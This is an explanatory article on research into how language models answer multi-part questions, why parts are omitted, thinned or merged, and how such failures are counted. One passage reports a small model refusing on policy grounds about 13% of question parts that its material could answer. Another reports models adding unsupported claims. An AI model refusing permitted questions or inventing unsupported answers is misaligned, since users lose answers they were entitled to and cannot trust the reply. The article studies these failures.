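# How language models answer compound questions, and why parts get left out

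## What a compound question is and what a complete answer would be

A compound question is one message that contains two or more questions, each of which needs its own answer. People send such messages to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models sometimes answer only some of the questions. A home baker might write:

> Why didn't my bread rise, what would happen if I baked it anyway, and is dry yeast or a starter better for a beginner?

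This message has three parts, which research papers usually call sub-questions. The first asks for a cause, the second asks about a hypothetical case, and the third asks for a comparison. All three are about the same failed dough, and the "it" in the second part makes sense only to someone who has read the first.

Messages like this are common, at least when people ask about their health. Annotators of *Qcorp*, a collection of 5,000 Chinese consumer health questions, gave 34% of them more than one topic tag. *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers* reports a share of 26% in an earlier set of 2,000. Topic tags only approximate the number of questions, because two questions about one treatment may share a tag. Both sets also date from before chatbots were widely used.

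### Five replies to the baker

| Outcome | Reply |
|---|---|
| Complete | The yeast was probably dead or the dough too cold. Baked now, the loaf would be flat and dense, though safe to eat. Dry yeast is better for a beginner, because it works within hours and needs no upkeep. |
| Second part thin | The yeast was probably dead or the dough too cold. Baking it wouldn't be great. Dry yeast is better for a beginner, because it works within hours and needs no upkeep. |
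| First and third parts merged | Starters are slow and fickle, so beginners often end up with flat dough, and dry yeast avoids the problem. Baked now, the loaf would be flat and dense. |
| Second part omitted | The yeast was probably dead or the dough too cold. Dry yeast is better for a beginner, because it works within hours and needs no upkeep. |
| First part openly declined | I can't tell why the dough failed without knowing your recipe and how warm your kitchen was. Baked now, the loaf would be flat and dense. Dry yeast is better for a beginner. |

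An omission is a part that the reply neither answers nor says is impossible to answer. A thin answer addresses the part, but with much less content or reasoning than the same question would get alone. Identifying one therefore requires comparing the two answers, since a terse model might say only "wouldn't be great" in both cases. Merging means giving one blended reply to two related parts, so that at least one of them gets no direct answer. The merged reply in the table never gives the cause of this baker's trouble, and the baker had not mentioned using a starter. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) list omission and blending among the typical errors of the models they tried on *Compound-QA*, a test set of compound questions.

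Openly declining to answer part of a question is different from leaving that part out. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) begins with a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires and whether a certain grade average is enough. The assistant's reference material covers only the first two. The assistant should answer those and say that it cannot answer the third, rather than fill the gap with a plausible figure.

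Mohammadi then gave two models three-part questions along with material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the model to answer only from the material and say what it didn't cover cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The test is small, with thirty cases by a single author, but it suggests that models can openly decline to answer a part and mostly don't unless asked. It doesn't show how often the models skipped the uncovered parts, because Mohammadi counted both silence and an honest "I don't know" as acceptable.

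### When a part counts as answered

Philosophers of language disagree about what makes a response an answer, and Cross and Roelofsen (2026) survey the proposals in *Questions*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For the logicians Belnap and Steel, a direct answer is one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", and it need not be true. "The yeast was dead" is still an answer to the baker even if the yeast was fine. In inquisitive semantics, a later approach, a response is an answer if it resolves the issue that the question raises, so a more informative response also counts. This fits the baker's case well, because a long paragraph on yeast answers the first part as long as the cause is somewhere in it.

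What resolves a question depends on what kind of question it is. On the philosopher van Fraassen's account, a why-question consists of a topic, a set of contrasting possibilities and a standard of relevance that comes from the context. When a baker asks why the dough did not rise, the topic is that it did not rise, and the relevant material is causes. The question leaves the contrast open. If the baker is comparing this dough with last week's, which rose with yeast from the same packet, then "dough needs live yeast" explains very little, while a colder kitchen might explain the difference. The question also presupposes that the dough did not rise. Theorists call a reply that denies this, perhaps after a look at a photograph, a corrective answer. Most of them do not count it as a direct answer, but it would be odd to call it an omission.

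Cross and Roelofsen discuss the question of whether Bill will come if Ann does. Replying that Ann isn't coming removes the issue without resolving it in the way the asker intended. For the hypothetical part, the reply "Don't bake it, start again" does nearly the same thing. It may be good advice, but it doesn't tell the baker what the loaf would be like. For the comparative part, the reply "either is fine" rejects the choice on offer, and a grader has to decide whether that is adequate. A reasonable rule would accept it if the reply gives a reason.

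Only the questions a person actually asked count as parts, even though any broad question can be broken down further. *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* (2024), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, used a prompt that asks for around twenty sub-questions per complex question, and sorted them into core, background and follow-up questions. If a baker asked "Why did my bread not rise?", the sub-questions would include ones about the age of the yeast, the temperature of the water and the amount of salt. A reply that skips the salt is less thorough, but it doesn't leave out anything the baker asked.

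### Multi-hop questions, problem batches and instruction lists

Hou and colleagues point out that most studies of several problems in one prompt use classification or other tasks with fixed answers. Few use messages like the baker's, so much of the evidence comes from tasks that resemble compound questions in one respect but differ in others.

A multi-hop question has one answer and several hidden steps. *Auto-Patching* (2025) gives the example of asking for the president of the company that a named person founded. The model must first identify the company and then its president. In the notation of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), each step applies a relation to an entity and yields the next entity, *e*ᵢ₊₁ = *r*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ), so *k* steps lead from the subject *e*₀ to the answer *e*ₖ. The entities in between, here the company, are called bridge entities, and the reply need not mention them. *Hop,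 Skip, and Overthink* (2025) ties each hop to a separate document and defines both the number of hops a model takes and the number the question requires.

Such tests can show whether a model uses the result of one step in the next, which matters for compound questions whose later parts build on earlier ones. They cannot show whether a model leaves parts out, because each question asks for only one answer, and skipping a step usually produces a wrong answer rather than a missing one.

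Prompts that batch several problems are closer to compound questions. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, put several classification or reasoning problems into one prompt and compared the accuracy per problem with the accuracy when each problem was asked separately. In the main test of *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) used only tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts when given the task alone, so a failure in the batch was unlikely to come from an inability to do the task.

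This design's strength is that each problem stays word for word the same while the problems around it change. That is harder to do with the baker's message, because "what would happen if I baked it anyway" means nothing by itself. However, a model has little to merge when the problems are unrelated, and right-or-wrong grading misses thin answers. Both teams also labelled the problems (Q1, Q2 and so on), so the model did not have to find the parts. Li and colleagues drew each batch from a single dataset and left mixed and dependent questions for future work. Mixing may well matter, because Wang and colleagues found that models did consistently worse on reasoning problems from several sources.

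An instruction list is one task with many conditions attached. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added one to ten compatible instructions on things like length, bullet points or letter case. A program checked whether the text followed each instruction. Each task stayed the same as instructions were added, so the experiment isolates the effect of load, which is the number of questions, instructions or items a model must handle in one response. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that as load rises, a model skips requirements, mixes up which items go together and keeps writing plausible text that no longer fits the task.

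Skipped requirements are a lot like omissions, and mixed-up correspondences are somewhat like merging. But an instruction to avoid capital letters doesn't require any content of its own, so one short text can satisfy ten such rules. Three questions need three answers, and each takes up room. Instruction lists are therefore good evidence about lost requirements but poor evidence about how a model divides its effort.

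### Two ways of counting success

The part-level rate is the share of all parts that get a correct or adequate answer. The all-parts rate is the share of messages in which every part gets one. Harada and colleagues defined the same pair of measures for instructions, and their formulas carry over. For *m* messages with *n* parts each, let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if part *j* of message *i* has an adequate answer and 0 if it has not:

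part-level rate = (1/*mn*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

all-parts rate = (1/*m*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so one failed part costs the whole message. Take an invented set of ten messages with three parts each:

| Messages | What went wrong in each | Adequate parts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing | 18 of 18 |
| 1 | One thin answer | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | Two parts merged, one of them without a direct answer | 2 of 3 |
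| 1 | One omission | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | Two omissions | 1 of 3 |

Twenty-five of the thirty parts are adequate, so the part-level rate is 83%. Six of the ten messages are complete, so the all-parts rate is 60%. Three of the thirty parts, or 10%, are missing.

The all-parts rate can also change while the part-level rate stays the same. If the same five failures had been spread across five messages, the all-parts rate would be 50%, and if they had been in only two, it would be 80%. The part-level rate would be 83% in both cases. The gap between the two rates usually grows with the number of parts per message.

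Scoring needs a rule for parts that the model openly declines to answer. Suppose the model declined one of the eighteen parts in the first row because the baker had asked about an oven without describing it. Counting that decline as a failure would lower the rates to 80% and 50%. It seems fairer to count a decline as adequate when nobody could have answered from the message, and to count a needless decline as a failure but not an omission.

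The rates also depend on the grader. Mohammadi labelled thirty parts by hand and agreed on 28 of them with a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. At that stage, the verdicts mostly separated answered parts from unanswered ones. After Mohammadi added a verdict for answers with an extra unsupported claim, agreement on a fresh thirty parts fell to 18, with mistakes on both sides. Spotting a thin answer takes similarly fine judgement, so counts of omissions are probably more reliable than counts of thin answers.

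### How a model produces a reply

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: P(*x*) = Πₜ P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

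A mechanism called attention lets each step draw directly on earlier text, including the user's message and what the model has already written. When the model reaches the question about dry yeast, it can still draw on the words "baked it anyway" and on its own two paragraphs about cold kitchens.

The reply ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches its length limit. The model predicts the end token the same way it predicts any other, so after a closing sentence on dry yeast, it may be the most likely next token even if the model hasn't answered the second part. No separate step checks whether each part has been answered, so any such check has to happen inside the model's computation or in the text it writes.

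Reasoning models do write such text, in a reasoning trace that comes before the final answer. There they can list the parts, try out answers and look for gaps. The length of the trace varies widely. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Li and colleagues measured an average of 689 tokens per question for Claude Opus 5 and 7,663 for Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small open model, counting trace and answer together.

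Post-training, the training that follows the first stage of text prediction, strongly affects the length and format of a model's replies. Lambert illustrates this with two models' responses to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no post-training, gave the name and then continued with text about governors, plant-breeding treaties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had post-training, answered in two sentences.

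In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training, people choose between whole replies. A reward model learns from those choices to give each reply a single score, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Lambert explains that raters on average often like longer, fuller answers, so the method tends to make models wordier. But the extra words may not go to the part of the question that needs them. A reply with three rich paragraphs on yeast and starters can get the higher score even if it never tells the baker how the bread would turn out.

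## How often language models leave parts unanswered

Models seldom leave out a stated part when the questions are short and the answers are easy to find. They fail on many more parts when each part is a hard problem, but researchers usually score a skipped problem as wrong, so the failures include wrong answers as well as omissions. The highest figures for missing content come from studies of sub-questions that the asker didn't state.

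### Three-part questions with gaps in the material

Mohammadi's November 2026 pilot is the closest match to the baker's message among the tests that score each part separately. It has five questions, about UK immigration, study abroad and software that applies for jobs. Each question has three stated parts, and a judge model scores each part. One question asks whether a visa applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members get it too.

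Mohammadi wrote six sets of reference material for each of five three-part questions. Three sets cover a single part each, one covers the first two parts, one covers the first and third, and one covers all three. This makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every case five times, which gave 450 parts per model.

The incomplete sets are meant to make an unsupported conclusion easy to draw. In the health example, the set with a gap in the middle includes the facts that the applicant pays the surcharge and that dependants have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but omits what the payment buys. A reader or a model could easily infer that healthcare is free for the whole family. Unsupported claims are therefore probably more common here than with randomly chosen material.

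| | Haiku, default | Llama, default | Haiku, added instruction | Llama, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Covered parts answered, with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 26% | 2% | 8% |
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 90% | 0% | 6% |
| All parts refused | 1% | 12% | 0% | 2% |

The top row comes closest to an omission rate, and by default it is close to zero. It counts parts the model openly declined to answer as well as parts it skipped without comment, so omissions of parts the material covered were no more common than the row suggests. The added instruction to stay within the material made Llama withhold some answers that the material contained.

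Mohammadi counted a part as refused when a model declined it on safety or policy grounds, and excluded such parts from the other three rows. By default, Llama refused about 54 of its 450 parts. Twenty-two of those were uncovered, so Llama refused about 32 of the 250 covered parts, or 13%. These refusals were explicit, so they aren't omissions, but the user still didn't get an answer that was in the prompt.

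The table counts parts that a model openly declined to answer together with parts it silently skipped, so it gives only an upper limit on silent skipping. By default, Haiku silently skipped at most 29% of parts and Llama at most 10%.

Haiku seems to respond "I don't know" more often when it can't answer any part of the question. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a report from a contest on answering from reference documents, gives results for questions with no supporting evidence. Haiku gave an "I don't know" response to 79% of them, while Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, did so for only 24%. The two tests used different questions and probably different instructions. Still, a model that has already answered two parts of a message may be more likely to answer the third as well, whether or not it has grounds to.

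The figures also depend on which model grades the replies. Haiku first graded its own replies and Llama's, and Mohammadi then had the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same replies. The pilot's main score is the share of parts that a model either answered using only the material or rightly made no claim about. With Haiku grading, Haiku scored 54% and Llama 44% in the default condition. With Sonnet grading, Haiku scored 30% and Llama 32%, a difference well within the margin of error.

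Most of the change came from added claims that Haiku had not flagged as a judge. Sonnet found added claims in 56% of Haiku's answers to covered parts, compared with 25% when Haiku was the judge, and in 41% of Llama's, compared with 26%. Mohammadi attributes most of this difference to Haiku's general leniency, though the data cannot rule out that Haiku also favoured its own answers. The figures for uncovered parts rose less, from 71% to 85% for Haiku's answers and from 90% to 93% for Llama's. Mohammadi's table comparing the two judges omits the rate of unanswered covered parts, but based on the hand checks described earlier, that rate is probably the least sensitive to the choice of judge.

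The pilot was small and the work of one person. Both judges came from one model family, the grading rules changed several times, and neither of the tested models was among the strongest of 2026. The near-zero figure for covered parts is still easy to believe, because the prompt contained the answer to each of those parts, whereas in an ordinary chat the model has to supply the answer itself.

### Several hard problems in one prompt

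*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave models much harder parts. It used seven existing tests of mathematics, science and programming, and joined several questions from the same test into one prompt. The questions were labelled Q1, Q2 and so on, and the prompt ended with an instruction to answer them one by one. A prompt contained up to twelve questions for simple school mathematics and up to five for the hardest tests.

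Each prompt started one question later in the test than the previous one, wrapping around at the end, so every question appeared once in each position. This kept a hard question from always coming last. *REST* measures accuracy per question rather than per prompt and counts unanswered questions as wrong.

The team tested 34 models. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model. The batch column is an average over four batch sizes.

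| Test | One question at a time | Several at once |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| MATH500 (mixed competition problems) | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4% | 40.8% |
| AIME 2024 (advanced school olympiad) | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| AIME 2025 (the next year's paper) | 68.8% | 37.2% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point when it was given twelve word problems in one prompt. But on AIME 2024, its accuracy fell to 67% with two problems in the prompt and 31% with five. Accuracy fell even more for other models on the same test, from 77% to an average of 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned on and from 54% to 17% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters.

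Pan and colleagues sorted the failures on AIME 2024 into six kinds, one of which is "question omission". In their example, the 7-billion-parameter model receives two problems, works at length on the first, gives a final answer of 996 and stops without addressing the second.

Two of their other categories can also leave an answer missing from the final reply. A "summary error" occurs when a model works out an answer in its reasoning trace but leaves it out of the final reply. "Output truncation" means the model hit its length limit, possibly before it reached the last problem. Someone who sees only the final reply could not tell either of these from a skipped question. The remaining three categories are endless repetition, a wrong answer format and plain reasoning errors.

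For DeepSeek-R1, Pan and colleagues write that skipped questions and reasoning errors together account for 42% of the loss. This seems to conflict with their remark that other kinds of error were rare or absent in that model, because it leaves 58% of the loss unexplained. Perhaps the 42% is a share of all questions rather than of the failures. Either way, the figure combines skipped questions with wrong answers, so it is only an upper bound on omissions. In Light-R1-7B, a smaller model, repetition and truncation made up 49% of errors.

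The scoring program looked for each answer inside a prescribed box, so it may also have counted a few answers as missing when they were there. When the researchers used a language model to pick out the answers instead, the small DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 67% to 71%, probably because the program had overlooked some answers.

The baker's three questions take about as much work as a school word problem, so the flat GSM8K result is the better guide to them. A message that asks for two proofs or three working programs is closer to the AIME problems in the table. *REST* gives good reason to expect failures on such messages, though many will be wrong answers that look complete.

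### Many short problems

*Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) found that models handle large numbers of short problems well. In its classification tests, seven models judged, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical or a film review was positive. They got 75.5% right when they were given one text at a time and 72.3% when they were given between 3 and 100 at once.

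*Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (2025), by the same three researchers, breaks this down by model. GPT-4 kept more than 90% of its single-text accuracy in every comparison. GPT-3.5 did so in only 57% of comparisons, and the seven models averaged 76%.

Wang and colleagues also counted the answers, which few others have done. They gave several models five sentences at a time and recorded how many verdicts the models returned.

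| Model | Accuracy on one sentence | Answers returned out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, with post-training | 80.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.2% | 5.0 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 66.6% | 5.08 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 63.0% | 0.03 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion parameters | 80.2% | 1.0 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | 78.2% | 1.2 |

FLAN-T5, an older family of models that Google trained to follow instructions, could do the task about as well as Llama but answered only about one sentence in five. Lack of ability therefore does not explain the omissions. They no longer showed up in the averages for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, both now old models, but an average can hide gaps. The larger GPT-3 averaged more than five answers per prompt, so some replies contained extras, and others may have fallen short.

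The format of the reply also affects how many parts get left out. Another version of the task required the same judgements, but the models had to list the numbers of all the texts in each class. Accuracy was 12 points lower, and some texts ended up in no class. When a model labels texts one after another, each text has its own line to fill, unlike in a list sorted by class or a prose answer. The perfect counts for Llama and GPT-3.5 may therefore be too optimistic for compound questions that call for prose.

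Everyday messages also tend to mix different kinds of question. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B mixed batches of reasoning problems and compared the results with the models' performance on the same kinds of problem alone. Accuracy on the mixed batches was lower in 82% of the comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points, and higher in the other 18%, by about 3 points. The study did not count missing answers separately.

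Some newer models still leave questions blank, at least in exams. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers 15 models and 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, and sorts each response as correct, incorrect, inconclusive or blank. Gemini 2.0 left 20.5% of the items blank. Grok 4.3 left none blank and always reached a conclusion, while Grok 2-vision failed mainly by giving wrong answers. These percentages don't carry over to chats, because exam items aren't parts of a user's message. They do suggest that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they leave items blank.

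### Parts that a question only implies

Language models leave a far larger share unanswered when the parts are narrower questions implied by a broad one. *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* tested three search-based answer engines from 2024, You.com, Perplexity AI and Bing Chat, on 200 broad questions. GPT-4 had broken the broad questions into about 4,000 core, background and follow-up sub-questions.

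One of the study's example questions is whether fresh or frozen vegetables are healthier. How freezing affects the nutrients is a core sub-question, because the main question can't be answered without it. The usual freezing methods are background, and differences in cost and taste are follow-ups.

| Share of sub-questions | You.com | Perplexity AI | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, covered in the answer | 42% | 54% | 49% |
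| Core, not covered although the engine had found the material | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| Core, not covered and no material found | 26% | 28% | 26% |
| Background, covered | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Follow-up, covered | 14% | 17% | 9% |

The engines missed about half of the core sub-questions. But the researchers had asked for answers of around 300 words, and the engines wrote 272 on average. Each question had about twenty sub-questions, so an answer of that length that covered them all would have had about fourteen words for each.

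People also disagree about which sub-questions belong in an answer. Five people sorted a sample of 200 sub-questions, and on average they agreed with the majority label only 75% of the time. One person asking why gas prices rose might want to know the current level of gas reserves, and another might not. Covering everything isn't desirable either, and skipping a follow-up point may be good judgement. When *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* compared coverage with people's preferences between pairs of answers, core coverage counted in an answer's favour, background coverage counted half as much, and follow-up coverage counted against it.

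The second row of the table is more worrying, because better search can't fix the problem. For You.com, more than half of the uncovered core sub-questions were ones for which the engine had already found a relevant passage. In *Search for Coverage*, Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search component to prefer documents that answer many sub-questions at once, and it covered 10% more of the relevant facts than strong existing methods. They measured the documents that the search returned, so their results don't show how many of those facts a model would include in its answer.

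Language models can also miss implied parts of a question in ordinary conversation. *Did Gemini Answer My Question?*, a blog post, describes an exchange in which the writer told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it and another chatbot had both missed the theme of segregation in an episode of *The X-Files*. The writer mentioned biased training data as a possible reason, then brought up a contrast with *Star Trek* and asked for Gemini's view of it. Gemini compared the two shows, but the writer had wanted to know why the chatbots missed the theme and felt that this question had gone unanswered.

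Yet the only explicit question in the published prompt is about the contrast, and Gemini answered it. The same writer often puts several unrelated questions in one message and reports getting point-by-point replies. This is one person's experience, but it fits the tests, in which models do better with parts clearly marked as questions.

### Health advice and other real use

Many patients' messages to their doctors contain several questions, so they would be a natural place to count omissions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, in which language models drafted replies to such messages. Common measures were the draft's length and its edit distance, which is how much a clinician changed it before sending. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and in real clinics nearly all of them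 needed edits. Edit distance doesn't show whether a clinician added a missing answer or cut padding.

Researchers define completeness in several ways, so a completeness score doesn't always measure whether a reply answers every part of a question. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reviews the definitions used for medical chatbots. Some researchers compare the reply with a reference answer. Others call a reply incomplete if it leaves out information and the omission could lead the patient to an unsafe decision. The review also cites a 2024 study in which Allen and colleagues ask whether the reply addresses all of the patient's sub-questions, which is the definition relevant here.

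A reply can be complete under one of these definitions and incomplete under another. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a new prescription and whether the clinic is open on Saturday. A reply that explains every danger of combining the drugs but ignores the opening hours is complete on safety, even though it leaves one of the two questions unanswered.

A model can answer the question asked and still score poorly for completeness. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) reports that LLM-jp-3.1, a Japanese model, scored −0.223 for completeness on HealthBench, a test of health advice in which faults can push a score below zero. In one case, a user with sickle cell anaemia needed advice on pain relief. The model suggested common painkillers, which answered the direct question, but left out how to recognise a pain crisis and other warning signs. The low score reflects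 missing safety advice, so it can't be used to count skipped questions.

Rating scales also make it harder to tell how often models skip parts of a question. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, rates completeness on a five-point scale. A reply gets a 1 if it doesn't answer the question, misses the central point or is mostly irrelevant, and a 2 if it is weak, vague or has major omissions. If a reply answered two of three parts well and skipped the third, its score would depend on how important the grader thought the third part was, and nobody could tell from the score alone that a part was missing.

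No one seems to have published an omission rate for ordinary chats, for the models of 2026 or for earlier ones. In principle, researchers could measure it without much difficulty by sampling real messages that contain more than one question, listing the stated parts of each, and having graders record whether the reply answered, openly declined or ignored every part. The graders could use Mohammadi's verdicts, with a separate one added for parts the reply ignored.

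### Whether people do better

Hou and colleagues assert that people answer every part of a compound question. Wang and colleagues suggest more cautiously that the models' trouble with small batches "may not be human-like". Neither claim rests on a test of people, and everyday experience gives reason to doubt the first, since an email that asks three questions sometimes gets only one answer. The setting probably matters too, because a person in an interview has to remember the questions while speaking, whereas someone replying to an email can reread them. The studies of patient messages compare people and models indirectly. Raters often judged the models' drafts to be as informative as clinicians' replies, and sometimes more so, which gives no sign that the clinicians were more thorough. But they rated whole replies, so their ratings can't show whether the clinicians or the models skipped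 more questions.

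## Factual, causal, hypothetical, comparative and evaluative questions

The baker asks for a cause, a prediction and a recommendation, and a model might handle one of these better than the others. Most of the evidence on this comes from Compound-QA, a test set that Hou and colleagues first presented in November 2024. They later revised the paper to include newer models. The revision is undated, but it cites work from July 2025 and was online by January 2026.

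### Five types of message

Compound-QA sorts whole messages, rather than single questions, into five types. The examples here are shortened from the paper's own.

| Type | Example | How the parts are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Factual statement | What is your favourite sport, and do you have any special habits when you play it? | Loosely, so they could swap places |
| Cause and effect | Why has online learning spread so quickly, and how does its popularity affect society? | The second part builds on the first |
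| Hypothetical analysis | If my event succeeds, how do I make the most of it? If it doesn't, how do I deal with the consequences? | Two branches of one scenario |
| Comparison and selection | What advantages does online learning have over the classroom, and what is the ideal way to ensure good teaching? | A comparison, then a choice |
| Evaluation and suggestion | How well do online education platforms work, what are their strengths and weaknesses, and what should they improve? | The last part rests on the others |

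The baker's message fits none of these types because it takes one part each from the causal, hypothetical and comparative types, so the scores are limited evidence about it. The types also differ both in the kind of thinking they call for and in how much their parts depend on each other. If models did worse on evaluation and suggestion than on factual statements, that could be because evaluating is hard or because the last part needs the earlier ones.

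### How the team made and checked the 1,500 questions

Hou and colleagues took passages and questions from existing tests. The "understanding" subset uses Adversarial QA, a reading test designed to be hard for language models. The "reasoning" subset mainly uses logic questions from the American law school admission test and civil service exams, and the "knowledge" subset uses questions about biomedical papers. They gave GPT-4o a passage, its original question and a prompt for one of the five types, and it wrote a message of two or three short questions.

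The messages then went through two filters, the first of which checked for keywords. A cause-and-effect message had to contain both a cause word such as "why" and an effect phrase such as "what impacts", and a hypothetical one needed "if" or something similar. Factual and evaluative messages needed only a question word, so the filter can't have removed many of them. For the second filter, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each message belonged to its type.

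GPT-4o also wrote a reference answer for each message, and people reviewed and corrected the answers. Three graduate students then scored every item from 0 to 2, where a 2 required a clear fit with the type and a complete answer. The team kept only items that all three gave a 2. The final set had 100 messages for each type in each subset, or 1,500 in total.

The messages are tidier than most of what people type. In the published examples, each part is a separate sentence with a question mark, and the model gets the source passage along with the questions. People would also be unlikely to ask some of the questions. For example, one message about a passage on the Roman Empire has questions about the first place mentioned, where it is, and which rivers formed Rome's Germanic frontier.

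### What the win rate measures

The first version of the paper tests eight open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The revision reports on nine models, including the newer Qwen3. All of them are far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

In the first version, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared each model's reply with the GPT-4o reference and chose one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. The win rate is the share of replies judged at least as good as the reference. The judge was instructed to consider whether a reply was helpful, relevant and concise, and whether it lacked important information. In the revision, the grade is the average of scores on three criteria, including completeness.

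A win rate is therefore a poor measure of omissions. A reply could lose because the reference was clearer, even if it skipped nothing, or it could skip a small part and still do well on the other criteria. Hou and colleagues had three graduate-level annotators compare 100 pairs of answers for clear format and complete content, and the judge agreed with the human verdict on 81% of them. That is decent agreement about which reply was better overall, but it doesn't measure whether every part got an answer.

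### Results by type

According to Hou and colleagues, models generally do best on factual questions, while evaluation and suggestion is hard for all of them. Averaging the eight models in the first version's table gives these win rates:

| Type | Understanding | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statement | 59.1% | 33.6% | 49.3% |
| Cause and effect | 46.0% | 42.0% | 42.1% |
| Hypothetical analysis | 47.9% | 35.3% | 41.1% |
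| Comparison and selection | 48.0% | 48.6% | 43.0% |
| Evaluation and suggestion | 37.6% | 40.4% | 37.6% |

The summary fits the understanding subset, where factual messages were the best type for six of the eight models. It doesn't fit the reasoning subset, where factual messages were no model's best type and had the lowest average win rate of the five types. Across all 24 combinations of model and subset, factual messages came first in nine, and evaluation and suggestion came last in twelve.

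The pattern the summary describes comes largely from the weaker models. In the understanding subset, Mistral's win rate was 67.5% on factual messages and 21.5% on evaluation and suggestion. Llama 3.1 scored slightly higher on evaluation and suggestion (44%) than on factual messages (40%). A difference that small means little, because each figure is based on 100 messages and has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

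The revision differs even more from the summary. Factual messages score highest in only 5 of its 27 combinations. They are Qwen3's lowest-scoring type in all three subsets. In the reasoning subset, it scored 49.7 on them and 88.2 on evaluation and suggestion, a gap too large to be due to chance.

These results don't establish that Qwen3 is worse at factual questions than evaluative ones, because each of its answers is compared with a reference answer, and GPT-4o may write stronger references for some types than for others. A short factual question leaves little room to improve on a correct reference, whereas a request for suggestions leaves plenty, so a newer model that writes fuller advice could often win. The subset also matters because a "factual" question about a logic puzzle may require solving part of the puzzle, and a wrong answer is easy to spot, whereas advice on the same material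 is harder to get plainly wrong.

### Other evidence on wording

Outside Compound-QA, there is little research on whether causal, hypothetical or comparative wording makes answers less complete. The nearest recent work is *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), in which Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues had scientists question a language model about papers the scientists had written. The team sorted 188 questions into eleven types and matched the errors to them. Incomplete answers were most prominent for procedural questions (those about how something was done), where they made up 44% of the errors.

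One of these questions was about how a team had tested a microphone array before using it. The model gave the place, the year and the number of faulty microphones. An expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it didn't mention the main test, which had produced most of the lessons. Under the definitions used here, this is closer to a thin answer than an omission. Most of the questions had only one part, so the finding only suggests that models may answer a "how was it done" part less fully than the other parts of a compound question.

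*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) includes causal questions, but it tests for false content rather than missing content. Eight of 17 answers to questions about causes contained a hallucination, as did both answers to questions about consequences. These are too few cases to show that causal questions differ from the rest. Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about completeness, since a model can avoid false statements by leaving things out.

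### The same questions asked one at a time

The comparison between types does not show how much combining questions in itself worsens the answers. To measure this, Hou and colleagues used a language model to split the compound questions, then put the resulting questions to the models separately. The splitting prompt asked for logically complete questions, each ending in a question mark. They used a second prompt to extract the answer to each part from the replies to the original messages, leaving out anything that answered a different part. This gave them two answers to each question, one from the reply to the compound question and one from asking the question alone.

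The answers from compound replies were significantly worse, and also shorter. This is the closest the literature comes to a direct test for thin answers, but a judge that favours long answers could explain some of the measured drop.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt included the instruction that "length should not affect your evaluation", but it also included an instruction to look for missing information that would be beneficial to include. Longer answers usually have fewer such gaps, so the instruction about length doesn't rule out a preference for longer answers. The 81% agreement with human annotators doesn't rule it out either, because the annotators were also looking at completeness and may have had the same preference, like the raters Lambert describes.

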